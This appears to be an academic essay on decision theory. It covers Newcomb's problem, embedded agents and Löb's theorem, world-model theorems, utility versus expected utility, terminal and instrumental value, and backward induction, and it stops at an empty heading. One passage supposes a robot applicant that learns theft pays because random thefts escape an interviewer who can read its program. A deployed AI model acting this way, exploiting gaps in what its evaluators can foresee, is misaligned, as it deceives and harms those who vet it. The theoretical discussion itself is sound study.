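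The causal argument for taking both boxes has the same form, with $1,000 in place of the pain. Whether it is good depends on what kind of independence we require. The contents of the closed box are causally independent of the choice, so a causal theorist can use them as states. But the choice is evidence about the contents, so an evidential theorist can instead use "the forecast is right" and "the forecast is wrong", which have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 whichever option the agent takes. Savage's formula then gives $990,000 for the closed box and $11,000 for both. The causal theorist will object that, with the boxes already filled, her choice determines whether the forecast is right. Savage's formula works with either set of states, so it can't settle the dispute.

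### Agents that predict their own choices

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares someone playing a video game with a robot acting in the world. The player isn't part of the game and has a fixed list of actions, given by the controller. The robot is part of its environment, so its own choice is another fact it may have beliefs about.

Those beliefs can make the evidential calculation impossible. A conditional probability is a ratio:

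P(*o* | *a*) = P(*o* and *a*) / P(*a*)

If the robot is certain that it won't take action *a*, both parts of the ratio are zero, and 0/0 is undefined. The robot then has no expected utility for *a*, so it can't judge whether *a* would have been better.

Demski and Garrabrant show that a robot that reasons by logical proof can do even worse. The robot wants only money and has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It knows its own program and knows that it will get whichever bill it picks up. The program searches for a proof of any statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get *x*, and if I take the $10 I get *y*", with *x* greater than *y*. The robot takes the $5 if the program finds a proof, and the $10 if the program runs out of time.

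This looks safe, because no such statement seems to be true. But in standard logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. Let S be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that S has a proof. Given enough time, the robot finds it and takes the $5.
2. The first half of S is then true, because the robot gets $5. The second half is true because the robot doesn't take the $10.
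3. So if S is provable, S is true. The robot's own system of logic is strong enough to prove this.
4. By a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, whenever such a system contains a proof that S is true if provable, it also contains a proof of S.

S therefore has a proof, and the robot finds it and takes the $5. Longer searches don't help, because the proof is valid.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that the program is slightly rigged, since it takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 otherwise. A fairer program would search for proofs about what the two actions lead to, shortest first, and act on the first it found. In this simple case it would take the $10. But in a world that is harder to predict, the sensible proof gets longer while the misleading one stays about the same length, so the program may find the misleading one first.

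If the robot were never certain of its choice, every conditional probability would be defined, but some could still be misleading. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) considers an agent that would take a certain action only if cosmic rays had damaged it. Suppose a robot always goes left, where there is $5, and would go right, where there is $10, only if its circuits were damaged. If repairs cost $1,000, the evidential value of going right is $10 − $1,000 = −$990, so the robot goes left. The causal reading avoids this mistake because going right wouldn't cause the damage. But the causal reading requires the robot to know what its actions would cause, including actions it never takes.

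The robot could learn this by occasionally acting at random, provided it can't predict when. Demski and Garrabrant think this often works, but they describe a case where it doesn't. A robot applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its program. A random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or regarded it as a one-off. The robot could then learn that stealing benefits it, although a robot that stole as a matter of policy would never get the job.

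They don't expect intelligent machines to leave $10 bills lying around. People choose $10 over $5 without difficulty, even when they know in advance that they will, but nobody can yet say exactly how people work out what taking the $5 would have led to.

### Richness and austerity

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025) proposes two requirements for any theory of an agent who regards herself as part of the world. The theory must cover everything she can think about, including her own actions (*richness*), and leave out anything she is certain can't happen (*austerity*).

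Savage's theory has two shortcomings. Its agent has no probabilities for her own acts, and she has to rank even impossible acts, such as one that leads to nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein prefer the theory of Jeffrey and Bolker, which doesn't require the agent to rank impossible acts. It treats "it will rain" and "I will take the $10" alike, as propositions with a probability and a desirability.

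Herrmann would rather receive a billion dollars than have fine weather next week. In Savage's theory, he must therefore prefer a coin toss between war and the billion to one between war and fine weather. But he would much rather learn that there will be either war or fine weather than that either there will be war or he will receive the billion. The billion is so unlikely that he would conclude from the second message that war is almost certain.

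Jeffrey and Bolker's theory is compatible with both the evidential and the causal readings, so adopting it doesn't settle Newcomb's problem. Austerity does deal with the undefined ratio, because an agent who is certain that she won't take the $10 leaves that action out and has no decision left to make. But if she is certain for a bad reason, the theory gives her no way to discover the mistake.

In the discussion that followed the essay, a defender of austerity argued that many thoughts about what might have been are really about the future. Someone who chooses between two rooms, finds hers empty and then learns that the other held $100 may say, "I should have gone into the other room." That thought is useful for what she learns from it about the next pair of rooms. This argument is convincing for repeated choices in which she learns what she missed, but it doesn't help with a choice she faces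 only once.

### What competent behaviour reveals

On any of these readings, the agent's probabilities could be badly wrong. But two theorems by researchers at Google DeepMind show that an agent that succeeds widely enough can't be badly wrong about its environment. The theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) applies to an agent that keeps doing well when its environment changes. The one in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) applies to an agent that can achieve many different goals in the same environment.

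| | Richens and Everitt | Richens and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the agent can do | Choose almost as well as possible after any of a large set of changes, when told what has changed | Achieve any goal of up to *n* successive sub-goals, with at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance of success |
| Main assumptions | The decision doesn't alter the parts of the environment that affect utility; the best choice depends on what the environment is like | The agent sees the whole environment and doesn't choose at random; the environment has finitely many states, all reachable from each other, and fixed rules |
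| What its behaviour determines | Which variables affect which, and how strongly, among those that affect utility | The probability of each next state, given the current state and action |
| Error | None for a perfect agent; for small shortfalls in utility, it grows in proportion | At most √(2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))), where P is the true probability |

Levine explains the idea behind the first theorem with an agent that chooses between two treatments. Suppose treatment B cures half of all patients, and treatment A works only on patients with a hidden trait. We vary the share of patients with the trait, tell the agent the share each time, and find that it switches from B to A when the share reaches 62.5%. If the agent chooses perfectly, the treatments must be equally good at that point, so A must cure 0.5 / 0.625 = 80% of patients with the trait. The proof repeats this method for every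 relevant probability. It fails only in rare, finely balanced environments, for example where a variable changes the spread of the results but not their average.

The second theorem also relies on finding where the agent switches. Suppose a stiff door opens on 30% of attempts. The agent's goal is either to pull a red lever and then have the door open at most *k* times in 100 attempts, or to pull a blue lever and then have it open more than *k* times. A perfect agent pulls the blue lever when *k* is small and the red one when *k* is large, and it switches when *k* is about 30. Dividing this switching point by 100 gives the probability that the door opens.

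A less successful agent reveals the same information if it can handle longer goals. If P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect, the bound guarantees an error of at most 0.1 when *n* is 51. For the same guarantee, *n* has to be 501 if the agent has only a tenth of the best possible chance of success. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that is perfect only at goals for the next step need not have learned the probabilities.

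Savage's theorem can assign beliefs even to an agent that acts at random, and those beliefs may have nothing to do with the real environment. Richens and colleagues recover the real probabilities because they assume that the agent succeeds and that we know its goal. They point out that this proves only that the agent's behaviour contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. They also assume that what the environment does next depends only on its current state and the agent's action, so their theorem doesn't cover a predictor that responds to how the agent chooses.

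*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the second theorem to agents that choose at random or see only part of their environment. The proof requires δ to be below 1/2, since otherwise an agent could pass by tossing a coin to choose between the two levers, which would reveal nothing. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to the hidden states and have no deadline, so the agent can achieve them by wandering at random, without knowing that it has succeeded. It needs the right probabilities only for its first move. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if agents were penalized for taking too long.

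A more serious limit is that real agents are good at some things and bad at others. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that for an imperfect agent that doesn't act at random and considers only the current state, no δ below 1 holds for goals of every length. So we can't make our estimates as accurate as we like by giving such an agent longer and longer goals.

They therefore test the agent on one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. When P is 0.5, δ is 0.01 and *n* is 100, their bound on the error is about 0.008, compared with 0.07 under the earlier theorem. Part of their bound doesn't shrink as *n* grows, so the advantage disappears for extremely long goals. The test also requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it, to check the agent against.

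Where an agent performs badly, its behaviour provably can fit a wrong model of the environment. In one experiment, researchers tested an agent in a maze with 625 positions, then put a key and a door where it had passed and a pen and paper where it had failed. The agent fetched the key and unlocked the door by a nearly optimal route, but it often got stuck going in circles when it was supposed to write on the paper.

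## Why utility and expected utility are different types

Richens and colleagues could recover an agent's beliefs from its behaviour because they knew its goal. In everyday arguments, people more often try to infer the goal from something the agent did. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky uses an example of how this can go wrong to explain why he gives utility and expected utility different types.

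### The mother and the truck

A philosopher asserts that everyone is ultimately selfish and cares only about their own states of mind. He says a mother helps her son because believing that he is well makes her happy. Someone objects that a mother might die pushing her son out of the path of a truck, which won't make her happy. The philosopher answers that she still valued that choice above the others, because of the feeling of importance she attached to it. Yudkowsky replies with a mock error message: "TYPE ERROR: No constructor found for Expected_Utility → Utility." A constructor is code that builds a value of one type from a value of another.

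Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. If the mother cares only about her own states of mind, her utility function gives the same number to any two outcomes in which her state of mind is the same.
2. Someone with a utility function like that would be unlikely to die for anyone else.
3. People sometimes do die for others, which is evidence against the philosopher's claim about utilities.
4. The philosopher replies that the mother valued her choice above the others. In the decision system, this means that her action had the highest expected utility.
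5. The system always chooses the action with the highest expected utility, whatever its utility function is. The reply would be equally true of a mother who cared only about her son, so it doesn't support the claim that she was selfish.

Suppose we allow the conversion anyway, and all the mother cares about in any outcome is how highly she valued the choice that led to it. Every outcome of an action *a* then has utility EU(*a*), and averaging these utilities gives EU(*a*) = EU(*a*). Any number satisfies that equation, so it gives her no reason to push her son clear instead of staying on the pavement.

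Yudkowsky argues that the mother's decision can be about her son even though she makes it in her head, which the philosopher might still doubt. He agrees that a mental state causes her action. She has to imagine her son alive, and imagining it doesn't make it so. But she imagines her son being alive, whereas a mother who cared only about her own mind would have to imagine herself *believing* that he was alive. These goals can lead to different choices. Suppose she could choose between a future in which he lives but she thinks he is dead, and one in which he dies but she thinks he is well. She will choose the first if she cares about him and the second if she cares only about her own mind.

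The philosopher's reply also mentioned a feeling, and a feeling can be part of an outcome. Suppose a moment of pride before the truck hits is worth 5 to the mother, being dead is worth 0, and decades of grief and guilt are worth −100. A completely selfish mother would then push her son clear. One reader of the essay defended selfishness in much this way, suggesting that the mother expects never to recover from her son's death and would rather have no state of mind than a terrible one.

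This version has no type error, but it makes a factual claim that could be false. It implies that if a drug could give the mother the same pride and remove all the grief and guilt, she would prefer to take it and let her son die. It seems very unlikely that every mother would. The egoist also has to explain why the decision feels so important to her if her son's life matters to her only through her feelings. There may be an explanation, but it will come from psychology rather than the notation.

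### Converting one into the other

Utility and expected utility are less different than Yudkowsky's analogy suggests. He compares them to wind speed and temperature, which are different things even though we can write both as real numbers. It makes no sense to ask whether a wind of 20 kilometres per hour is more than a temperature of 15 degrees, but the patient with the infection can compare an outcome with an action. Living with lasting damage has a utility of 0.8 for her and surgery has an expected utility of 0.70, so she would rather have the damage for certain than have the surgery. On the scale 10*u* + 5, the numbers become 13 and 12, and her preference stays the same.

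The comparison works because a guaranteed outcome is also a lottery, with one outcome of probability 1. An action that is sure to leave the patient with lasting damage has an expected utility of 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. The utility of any outcome therefore equals the expected utility of an action that is sure to produce it. A better analogy might be a person's height and the average height of a group. Both are in centimetres, and the average height of a group of one is that person's height. But if we know only that a larger group has an average height of 170 centimetres, we don't know how tall anyone in it is.

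In the same way, penicillin's expected utility of 0.9 doesn't determine the utilities of the sister's living and dying. They could be 1 and 0, as before. They could also be 0.5 and 4.5, since 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.9, and then the agent would want her dead. We can work out the utilities if we know more. Suppose we also know that withholding the drug has an expected utility of 0.3. Writing L for the utility of her living and D for that of her dying, we have

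0.9L + 0.1D = 0.9

0.3L + 0.7D = 0.3

and the only solution is L = 1 and D = 0. In general, we need to know the probabilities, and we need at least as many actions as outcomes, with probabilities that differ enough for the equations to have a single solution. The philosopher had one action, and knew only that the mother ranked it first.

Yudkowsky's other comparison, with whole numbers and decimals, fits better. A program can turn 3 into 3.0 without losing anything, but it can't turn 2.7 into a whole number without changing its value. A programming language that automatically converted utilities into expected utilities, but not the reverse, would catch the philosopher's mistake just as well as one that converted in neither direction.

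### What a terminal value is

Yudkowsky first defines terminal values in plain English, as things that are desirable whatever their further consequences. He then points out that he wouldn't save his sister if doing so caused a black hole to swallow the Earth, even though he seems to value her life for its own sake. The notation alone doesn't resolve this conflict, because it assigns utilities only to complete outcomes, and "my sister lives" is only part of one. He therefore describes a terminal value as "a term in the utility function over the total outcome". This makes sense only if the utility function can be split into terms, and he doesn't say when it can.

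Here is a utility function that can be split:

| | Earth survives | Earth is destroyed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sister recovers | 1 | −1,000 |
| Sister dies of pneumonia | 0 | −1,001 |

The sister's recovery adds 1 to utility whether or not the Earth survives, and the Earth's destruction subtracts 1,001 whether or not she recovers. Her recovery is therefore a terminal value worth 1. An agent who lets her die to save the Earth still values her recovery, but values the Earth's survival more.

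In general, suppose that *x* and *x*′ are two ways one feature of the outcome could turn out, and *y* and *y*′ are two ways everything else could turn out. The utility function splits into a term for each if, for every choice of these,

U(*x*, *y*) − U(*x*′, *y*) = U(*x*, *y*′) − U(*x*′, *y*′)

This condition is called additive separability. It means that changing the first feature makes the same difference to utility whatever else is true.

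We can test whether an agent's utility function splits by offering the agent two lotteries on a coin toss. In the first, heads means the sister recovers and the Earth survives, and tails means she dies and the Earth is destroyed. In the second, heads means she recovers but the Earth is destroyed, and tails means she dies but the Earth survives. In both lotteries, she and the Earth each have an even chance of surviving, and the only difference is which results go together. With the utilities in the table, each lottery has an expected utility of −500, so the agent is indifferent. An agent whose utility function doesn't split will prefer one lottery to the other in at least some cases like this.

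The table isn't very realistic, though. If a black hole swallows the Earth, the sister dies anyway, so curing her pneumonia may be worth nothing. If we change −1,001 to −1,000, the first lottery is worth −499.5 and the second is still worth −500. The function then no longer splits, so "sister recovers" is no longer a terminal value in this strict sense. We might fix this by using a different feature, such as how many years she lives. Whether a utility function has a term for something can therefore depend on how we divide up the outcomes.

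Fixes of this kind may not work for some features. Ten more years of life might always be worth having, but be worth more to someone who is happy. We could still call long life a terminal value in a weaker sense, because it would always make an outcome better, but it wouldn't add a fixed amount.

Bradley doubts that people have many values that are unconditional in even a weaker sense. He discusses the economist Ken Binmore's definition, under which a preference is intrinsic if nothing we could learn would change it. Bradley argues that health fails this test because we wouldn't want it if it made others envious enough to kill us. That is a good objection to Binmore's definition, but not to the idea of a term in a utility function. Learning about the envy changes how likely we think we are to be killed, and health could still add as much as before to any outcome in which everything else is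 the same. Bradley is right, however, that maximising expected utility doesn't require terminal values of this kind, because the formula works equally well with a utility function that doesn't split into separate terms.

### For its own sake, and in itself

Philosophers have an older vocabulary for things we value as ends, with two distinctions. Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, argues that people often confuse one with the other. The first is between *final* goods, which are valuable for their own sake, and *instrumental* goods, which are valuable for the sake of something else. The second is between *intrinsic* goods, which are valuable because of what they are like in themselves, and *extrinsic* goods, which get their value at least partly from their relations to other things.

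Traditionally, philosophers assumed that anything valuable for its own sake must be valuable because of what it is like in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes G. E. Moore's test, which is to consider whether a thing would be good if it existed in complete isolation. Separability is a different condition, which requires that the thing make the same difference in every setting. A pleasure that would be good on its own, but adds less to a life that already has plenty of pleasure, would pass Moore's test but not be separable.

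Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, argues that a thing's value for its own sake may depend on its relations to other things, and even on its usefulness. His best-known example is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. We might think the world is richer for having that pen in it, but not for having an exact copy. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *A Distinction in Value* (1999), also hold that some final values are not intrinsic, such as the value of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. Korsgaard's example is a mink coat, which a person might want in the way they want adventure or peace of mind, although nobody would have thought of coats if people didn't get cold.

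Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, argues that none of these things has final value. If the pen is valuable for its own sake, that is because it was useful in freeing slaves, and its usefulness was valuable because freeing slaves was. The pen's value therefore comes from the value of something else, which final value isn't supposed to do. Tucker thinks the pen has sentimental value instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a possible reply, that a thing might be valuable in its own right for being a means to some end, whatever the end is worth. That doesn't seem to account for the pen's value, because Lincoln must have used other pens to write letters that nobody remembers, and they were means to an end too.

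Terminal value is closest to final value. A utility function can include a term for the pen, because an outcome can include a thing's history as well as its physical properties. "Lincoln's pen survives" could have a higher utility than "a perfect copy survives", even if nobody finds out which pen it is. The function leaves out *why* the pen matters, which is what Kagan and Tucker disagree about. A utility function also belongs to a particular agent, whereas many philosophers use "intrinsic value" for a kind of moral goodness that doesn't depend on what any agent wants.

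### One scale for actions, events and outcomes

The distinction between utility and expected utility assumes that we can tell outcomes from gambles. Savage gave "a refreshing swim with friends" as an example of an outcome. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, points out that a swimmer might get cramp and might then drown. How much someone wants to swim depends on how likely she thinks these are, so the swim is itself a gamble.

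Jeffrey and Bolker's theory makes no such distinction, since it treats actions, events and outcomes alike as propositions with a probability and a desirability. One attraction of this approach, according to Bradley, is that it treats rain the same way for a farmer, to whom it is a state of the world, and for a shaman who performs rain dances, to whom it is a consequence.

If A and B can't both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is

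D(A or B) = [P(A) × D(A) + P(B) × D(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

This is the average of the two desirabilities, weighted by how likely each proposition is if one of them is true. Suppose a woman on holiday has these probabilities and desirabilities, where 0 is the desirability of her situation before she learns anything more:

| | Probability | Desirability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swims, no cramp | 0.45 | 10 |
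| Swims, gets cramp, survives | 0.049 | 0 |
| Swims, gets cramp, drowns | 0.001 | −1,000 |
| Doesn't swim | 0.5 | −7 |

D(swims and gets cramp) = (0.049 × 0 + 0.001 × (−1,000)) / 0.05 = −20

D(swims) = (0.45 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20)) / 0.5 = 7

The first calculation treats "swims and gets cramp" as a gamble, and the second treats it like an outcome. The formula can use −20 without any record of how we got it.

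Yudkowsky's system fits easily into this framework. If there is a finite list of outcomes, we can define the desirability of any proposition as the average utility of the outcomes in which it is true, weighted by their probabilities. A complete outcome's desirability is then its utility, and on the evidential reading an action's desirability is its expected utility. One philosopher who commented on Yudkowsky's essay thought that assigning values to propositions this way was itself a type error, because only a complete description of the world should have a value. But this framework treats complete descriptions as propositions too, so there is only one type and no type error.

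The philosopher's argument about the mother is still bad in Jeffrey's theory. "I push my son clear" may be highly desirable to her, but its desirability is an average, which doesn't show whether her son's survival or her own feelings contributed more. To find out, we would have to compare more specific propositions, such as "he lives and I feel nothing" and "he dies and I feel proud". Distinguishing the types makes the mistake easier to catch, but the argument is mistaken even without that distinction.

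There is also a reason to give actions a separate number in Jeffrey's theory. Broome discusses a game between twins who think alike. If both act nicely, each gets 5, and if both act nastily, each gets 1. If only one acts nastily, that twin gets 7 and the other gets 0. Suppose each twin believes the other will make the same choice with probability 0.9. Acting nicely then has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and acting nastily has a desirability of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But whatever one twin does, the other does better by acting nastily, so a causal decision theorist would say that each should act nastily.

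Broome suggests that desirability still correctly measures how *good* it would be for a twin to act nicely. She would be pleased to learn that she was going to act nicely, since her twin probably would too. But desirability may be the wrong measure of what to *choose*. A causal theorist who accepts this needs two quantities, one for how welcome an action would be as news and another for how good it is as a choice. Yudkowsky also distinguishes two quantities, but for a different reason.

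### What the preferences determine

Like Savage, Bolker derived the numbers from preferences. One of his conditions is that if A is better than B and they can't both be true, "A or B" must rank between them. Broome notes that this is much weaker than independence, because the agent never has to consider mixtures with arbitrary probabilities. "A or B" uses the probabilities she already gives A and B.

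A second condition lets us compare probabilities. Suppose A and B are equally desirable, and C is much worse. The more likely A is, the less C lowers the desirability of "A or C". If the agent finds "A or C" and "B or C" equally desirable, A and B must be equally likely. The condition requires this test to give the same answer whichever C we use, provided that no two of the three propositions can both be true and C isn't as desirable as the other two. Broome admits that it is hard to see why anyone should accept this condition unless they already accept expected utility theory, but he thinks Savage's corresponding condition has the same weakness.

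These preferences leave more open than Savage's do. Suppose that nothing the swimmer can think of has a desirability of 20 or more. We can multiply the probability of each proposition by 1 − 0.05D, where D is its desirability, and divide its desirability by the same amount:

| | New probability | New desirability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swims, no cramp | 0.225 | 20 |
| Swims, gets cramp, survives | 0.049 | 0 |
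| Swims, gets cramp, drowns | 0.051 | −19.6 |
| Doesn't swim | 0.675 | −5.2 |

The probabilities still add up to 1, and the averaging formula still holds. The new desirability of swimming is about 10.8. Every proposition keeps its place in the ranking, because D / (1 − 0.05D) increases whenever D does. So her preferences are the same whether she sees drowning as a disaster with a probability of one in a thousand or as a much milder misfortune with a probability of one in twenty. According to Broome, an agent's preferences determine her probabilities only if her desirabilities have no upper or lower limit. In that case they also determine her desirabilities, apart from their scale and zero point.

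This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to infer beliefs from preferences, though Savage's theory has a similar problem if the value of a prize can depend on the state. It matters less to someone who starts with probabilities and desirabilities and uses the formula only to check that they are consistent.

### No outcomes at the bottom

Bolker also assumed that the agent can always divide a proposition into more specific ones. Even "swims, gets cramp, drowns" covers many possibilities, such as a quick death or a slow one, and its −1,000 is an average over them. Every proposition's desirability therefore depends on the agent's beliefs, so a utility function in Yudkowsky's sense has nothing to apply to. Broome thinks this is a strong challenge to the distinction between outcomes and gambles, but perhaps not a fatal one. A complete possible world might count as an outcome, because it leaves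 nothing uncertain.

Demski's agent, which evaluates only the things it can think about, also doesn't need complete worlds, as long as its evaluations fit the averaging formula. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, he writes that he finds it hard to believe people have a utility function, even approximately, but much easier to believe they have expectations about how good various events would be. Ben Pace, in a favourable review, adds that if he had woken up in a world of magic wands and spells, he would still have been able to act. This suggests that people can have beliefs and preferences before they have any idea what the world is ultimately made of.

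Demski later conceded that he had combined separate issues into a false choice. Someone can believe that complete worlds have utilities without thinking that an agent must be able to compute those utilities. The agent could work with expected utilities for events, as Demski recommends, and a utility function over worlds could explain why those expectations are consistent with one another.

The critical review published with the essay questions whether the expectations would be any easier to compute. Demski's agent had a simple probability of pressing the button on each day. The reviewer instead imagines choosing a computer program at random, by tossing coins, and pressing the button when the program stops running. This process is easy to simulate for any number of days. But the probability of ever pressing the button is the probability that a randomly chosen program eventually stops, which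 no computer can calculate to arbitrary accuracy. So the agent can't calculate the desirability of its own situation, even though it never has to evaluate a complete world.

Demski hopes to handle such cases with *logical induction*, a method of revising estimates so that nobody can easily exploit them by betting against the agent. The reviewer isn't convinced this works. An agent could act on a rough estimate of the probability, but the averaging formula only requires its estimates to be consistent with each other, and many bad estimates meet that requirement.

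## How instrumental value arises from intermediate events

Someone throws a rock, the rock hits a branch, and an apple falls to the ground. In Yudkowsky's decision system, throwing the rock is an action and the apple on the ground is an outcome. The conditional probability function relates the action directly to the outcome, so the system leaves out the rock's flight and the blow to the branch. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, he points out that the system therefore has no instrumental values. It still assigns a number to giving penicillin, but not to the penicillin reaching the patient's bloodstream, because that happens between the action and the outcome.

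### A trip to buy chocolate

Yudkowsky reintroduces instrumental value with the example of a woman at home who wants chocolate. Her utility is 1 if she eats chocolate tonight and 0 if she doesn't. She can drive to the shop. The car will get there with probability 0.95, and the shop has chocolate in stock with probability 0.9. Or she can phone for a chocolate pizza, which will arrive with probability 0.7. If she drives, she'll be back too late to order the pizza.

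To value each event along the way, we start at the end and work backwards:

Being at the shop: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

Being in the car: 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.855

Since 0.855 is more than 0.7, she picks up her keys. Then she hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the shop.

| Event | Value before the news | Value after the news |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eating chocolate | 1 | 1 |
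| Being at the shop | 0.9 | 0 |
| Being in the car | 0.855 | 0 |
| Having ordered a pizza | 0.7 | 0.7 |

She puts the keys down and phones for the pizza. Her utility function hasn't changed, and she likes chocolate as much as ever. Only one probability has changed, and the values of the shop and the car fell because they depended on it.

Few people get this wrong when shopping, but Yudkowsky thinks people often do when arguing about politics. Two people may both want less crime and disagree only about whether banning guns would reduce it, yet each may decide that the other wants people to die. Less crime is itself probably valuable mostly for the sake of other things, such as people's lives and happiness. We can test this by asking whether we would still want less crime if it did nothing for those things, though Yudkowsky warns that such questions are easy to get wrong.

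### Working backwards

The method used for the chocolate is *backward induction*. It gives each situation a value, which is the expected utility of being in that situation and choosing as well as possible from then on. The rule that assigns these values is the *value function*, V. For a situation *s*,

V(*s*) = max over *a* of Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × V(*s*′)

The sum runs over the situations *s*′ that might come next, and "max over *a*" means that we take the act with the highest sum. When no acts remain, V is the utility of the outcome. If the woman also enjoyed driving, we would add the utility of the drive at the step where it happens.

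This saves a lot of computation. With ten possible acts at each of six steps, a system that treats every sequence as a separate action must evaluate 1,000,000 sequences. If only 20 different situations can arise at each step, backward induction evaluates 10 acts in each of 20 situations at each of 6 steps, for a total of 1,200 evaluations.

A fixed sequence of acts can't respond to events, so the woman needs a policy, which tells her what to do in every situation. Choosing one of 10 acts in each of 20 situations at each of 6 steps gives 10¹²⁰ possible policies. The same 1,200 evaluations find the best of them, so the saving is even larger than for fixed sequences.

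But this depends on there being few situations. If 20 yes-or-no facts matter at each step, there are more than a million situations, and backward induction needs about 63 million evaluations, more than checking every fixed sequence would take. Researchers call this the *curse of dimensionality*.

Backward induction also explains why information is worth having. Suppose the woman can ring the shop before she leaves and ask whether it has any chocolate. If it does, she drives, and her chance of success is 0.95. If it doesn't, she orders the pizza. Her expected utility is now

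0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.925

so the call is worth 0.07 to her, although she has no interest in the shop's stock for its own sake. Levine contrasts this with a model from neuroscience in which an agent values information directly, according to how much it expects to learn from its next observation. He describes this as a cheaper substitute for planning. It is also cruder. If the pizza were certain to arrive, the call couldn't improve the woman's prospects, but an agent of the other kind would still see some value in making it.

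### How people choose subgoals

People can reduce the work further by choosing an intermediate goal. Suppose the woman knows what situation she needs to be in after three of the six steps. She can look for a way to get there, then for a way to get from there to the end. Each half has 1,000 possible sequences, so she has to consider at most 2,000, compared with 1,000,000 for the whole trip.

Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, propose that people choose subgoals for this reason. In their example, someone at work needs to go to the post office, a trip she has rarely made. She knows how to get to a café roughly on the way, and the rest is easy from there. The café might not be on the shortest route, but part of its value is that it makes a route easier to find. The value function leaves that part out because it is defined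 as if thinking took no effort.

Their model scores a set of subgoals by the length of the resulting routes plus the time a search program takes to find them, averaged over all the trips someone might make. To test it, they analysed data from 806 of the people they recruited online. Each person learned one of 30 networks of eight places by making trips around it, seeing only the connections from the current place. The researchers then asked, for ten trips, which place the person would visit along the way and which they would set as a subgoal.

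The best version of the model predicted the answers better than two rival theories in which people divide the network into regions. A simpler rule, called *betweenness centrality*, did better still. It scores each place by how often it lies on the shortest route between two others, so a bridge between two halves of a town would score highly. It usually ranks the same places highly as the model does, and Correa and colleagues suggest that people use something like it as an approximation. They don't know how people do this, since calculating it exactly would require finding the shortest route between every pair of places.

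The evidence comes mostly from people's own reports of their subgoals, which matched their behavior only loosely. When several routes were equally short, the one a person had taken agreed with the subgoal they later named 75.4% of the time, compared with the 70.5% expected if they had chosen routes at random. Participants also read in the instructions that subgoals might help, so the experiment is better evidence about which subgoals people choose than about how often they use them.

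### Why instrumental values don't add up

Eating the chocolate was worth 1, being at the shop 0.9 and being in the car 0.855. These add up to 2.755, but the trip can produce only one helping of chocolate, worth 1, so the sum counts the same chocolate several times. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* explains that instrumental value is a "nonlocal property" of an event, because it depends on what comes later. Terminal value is usually local, so once the woman has enjoyed the chocolate, that enjoyment counts whatever happens next.

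The *changes* in value do add up, and their sum is the final utility minus the starting value. At home, the woman's prospects are worth 0.855, because she can get into the car. If all goes well, their value rises by 0.045 when she reaches the shop and by another 0.1 when she finds the chocolate, ending at 1. If the car breaks down, the value falls by 0.855 to 0.

An agent does not need a terminal value for each of its means. Yudkowsky's example is an agent that cares only about spreading its genes. If it knows that starving would stop it from having descendants, it will eat, even if it does not value eating for its own sake. Similarly, people open car doors to get into their cars without valuing the act in itself.

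### The car door and the steam shovel

Backward induction gave "being in the car" a single value, however the woman got in. That is legitimate only if the way she got in makes no difference to what happens next:

P(reaches the shop | in the car, how she got in) = P(reaches the shop | in the car)

This holds if she can choose between the driver's door and the passenger's. In Yudkowsky's other example, she rips off the door with a steam shovel. She could then get in the car, but the 0.855 would no longer apply, because the car probably wouldn't drive. He calls instrumental value a "leaky abstraction", a programmer's term for a simplification that sometimes fails to hide the details underneath. When it fails, the agent has to calculate the expected utility again instead of using the stored value.

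We could fix the calculation by splitting the situation into "in a working car" and "in a wrecked car". But every split adds situations, and the method saves work only when there are few of them. A planner therefore has to leave out some differences and notice when one it left out matters.

In 2025, Wentworth and Lorell argued that instrumental goals carry implicit limits that terminal goals lack. In the steam shovel example, the woman wants to be in the car only because it will take her to the shop, so her goal includes an unstated condition that the car must still work. If she also needs the car tomorrow, she has a reason not to ruin the engine on the way. Someone whose only terminal goal was to be inside that car by noon would have no reason to object to the shovel.

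But these limits come from the other things the agent cares about, which can limit a terminal goal too, as the black hole limited the goal of saving the sister. The limits on an instrumental goal can also be very weak. If the woman cared only about eating chocolate tonight, she would have no reason to keep the car in one piece after she got home. The remaining difference is that a terminal goal can be the only thing an agent cares about, whereas an instrumental goal always serves something else, which limits how the agent may pursue it.

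### Rewarding progress

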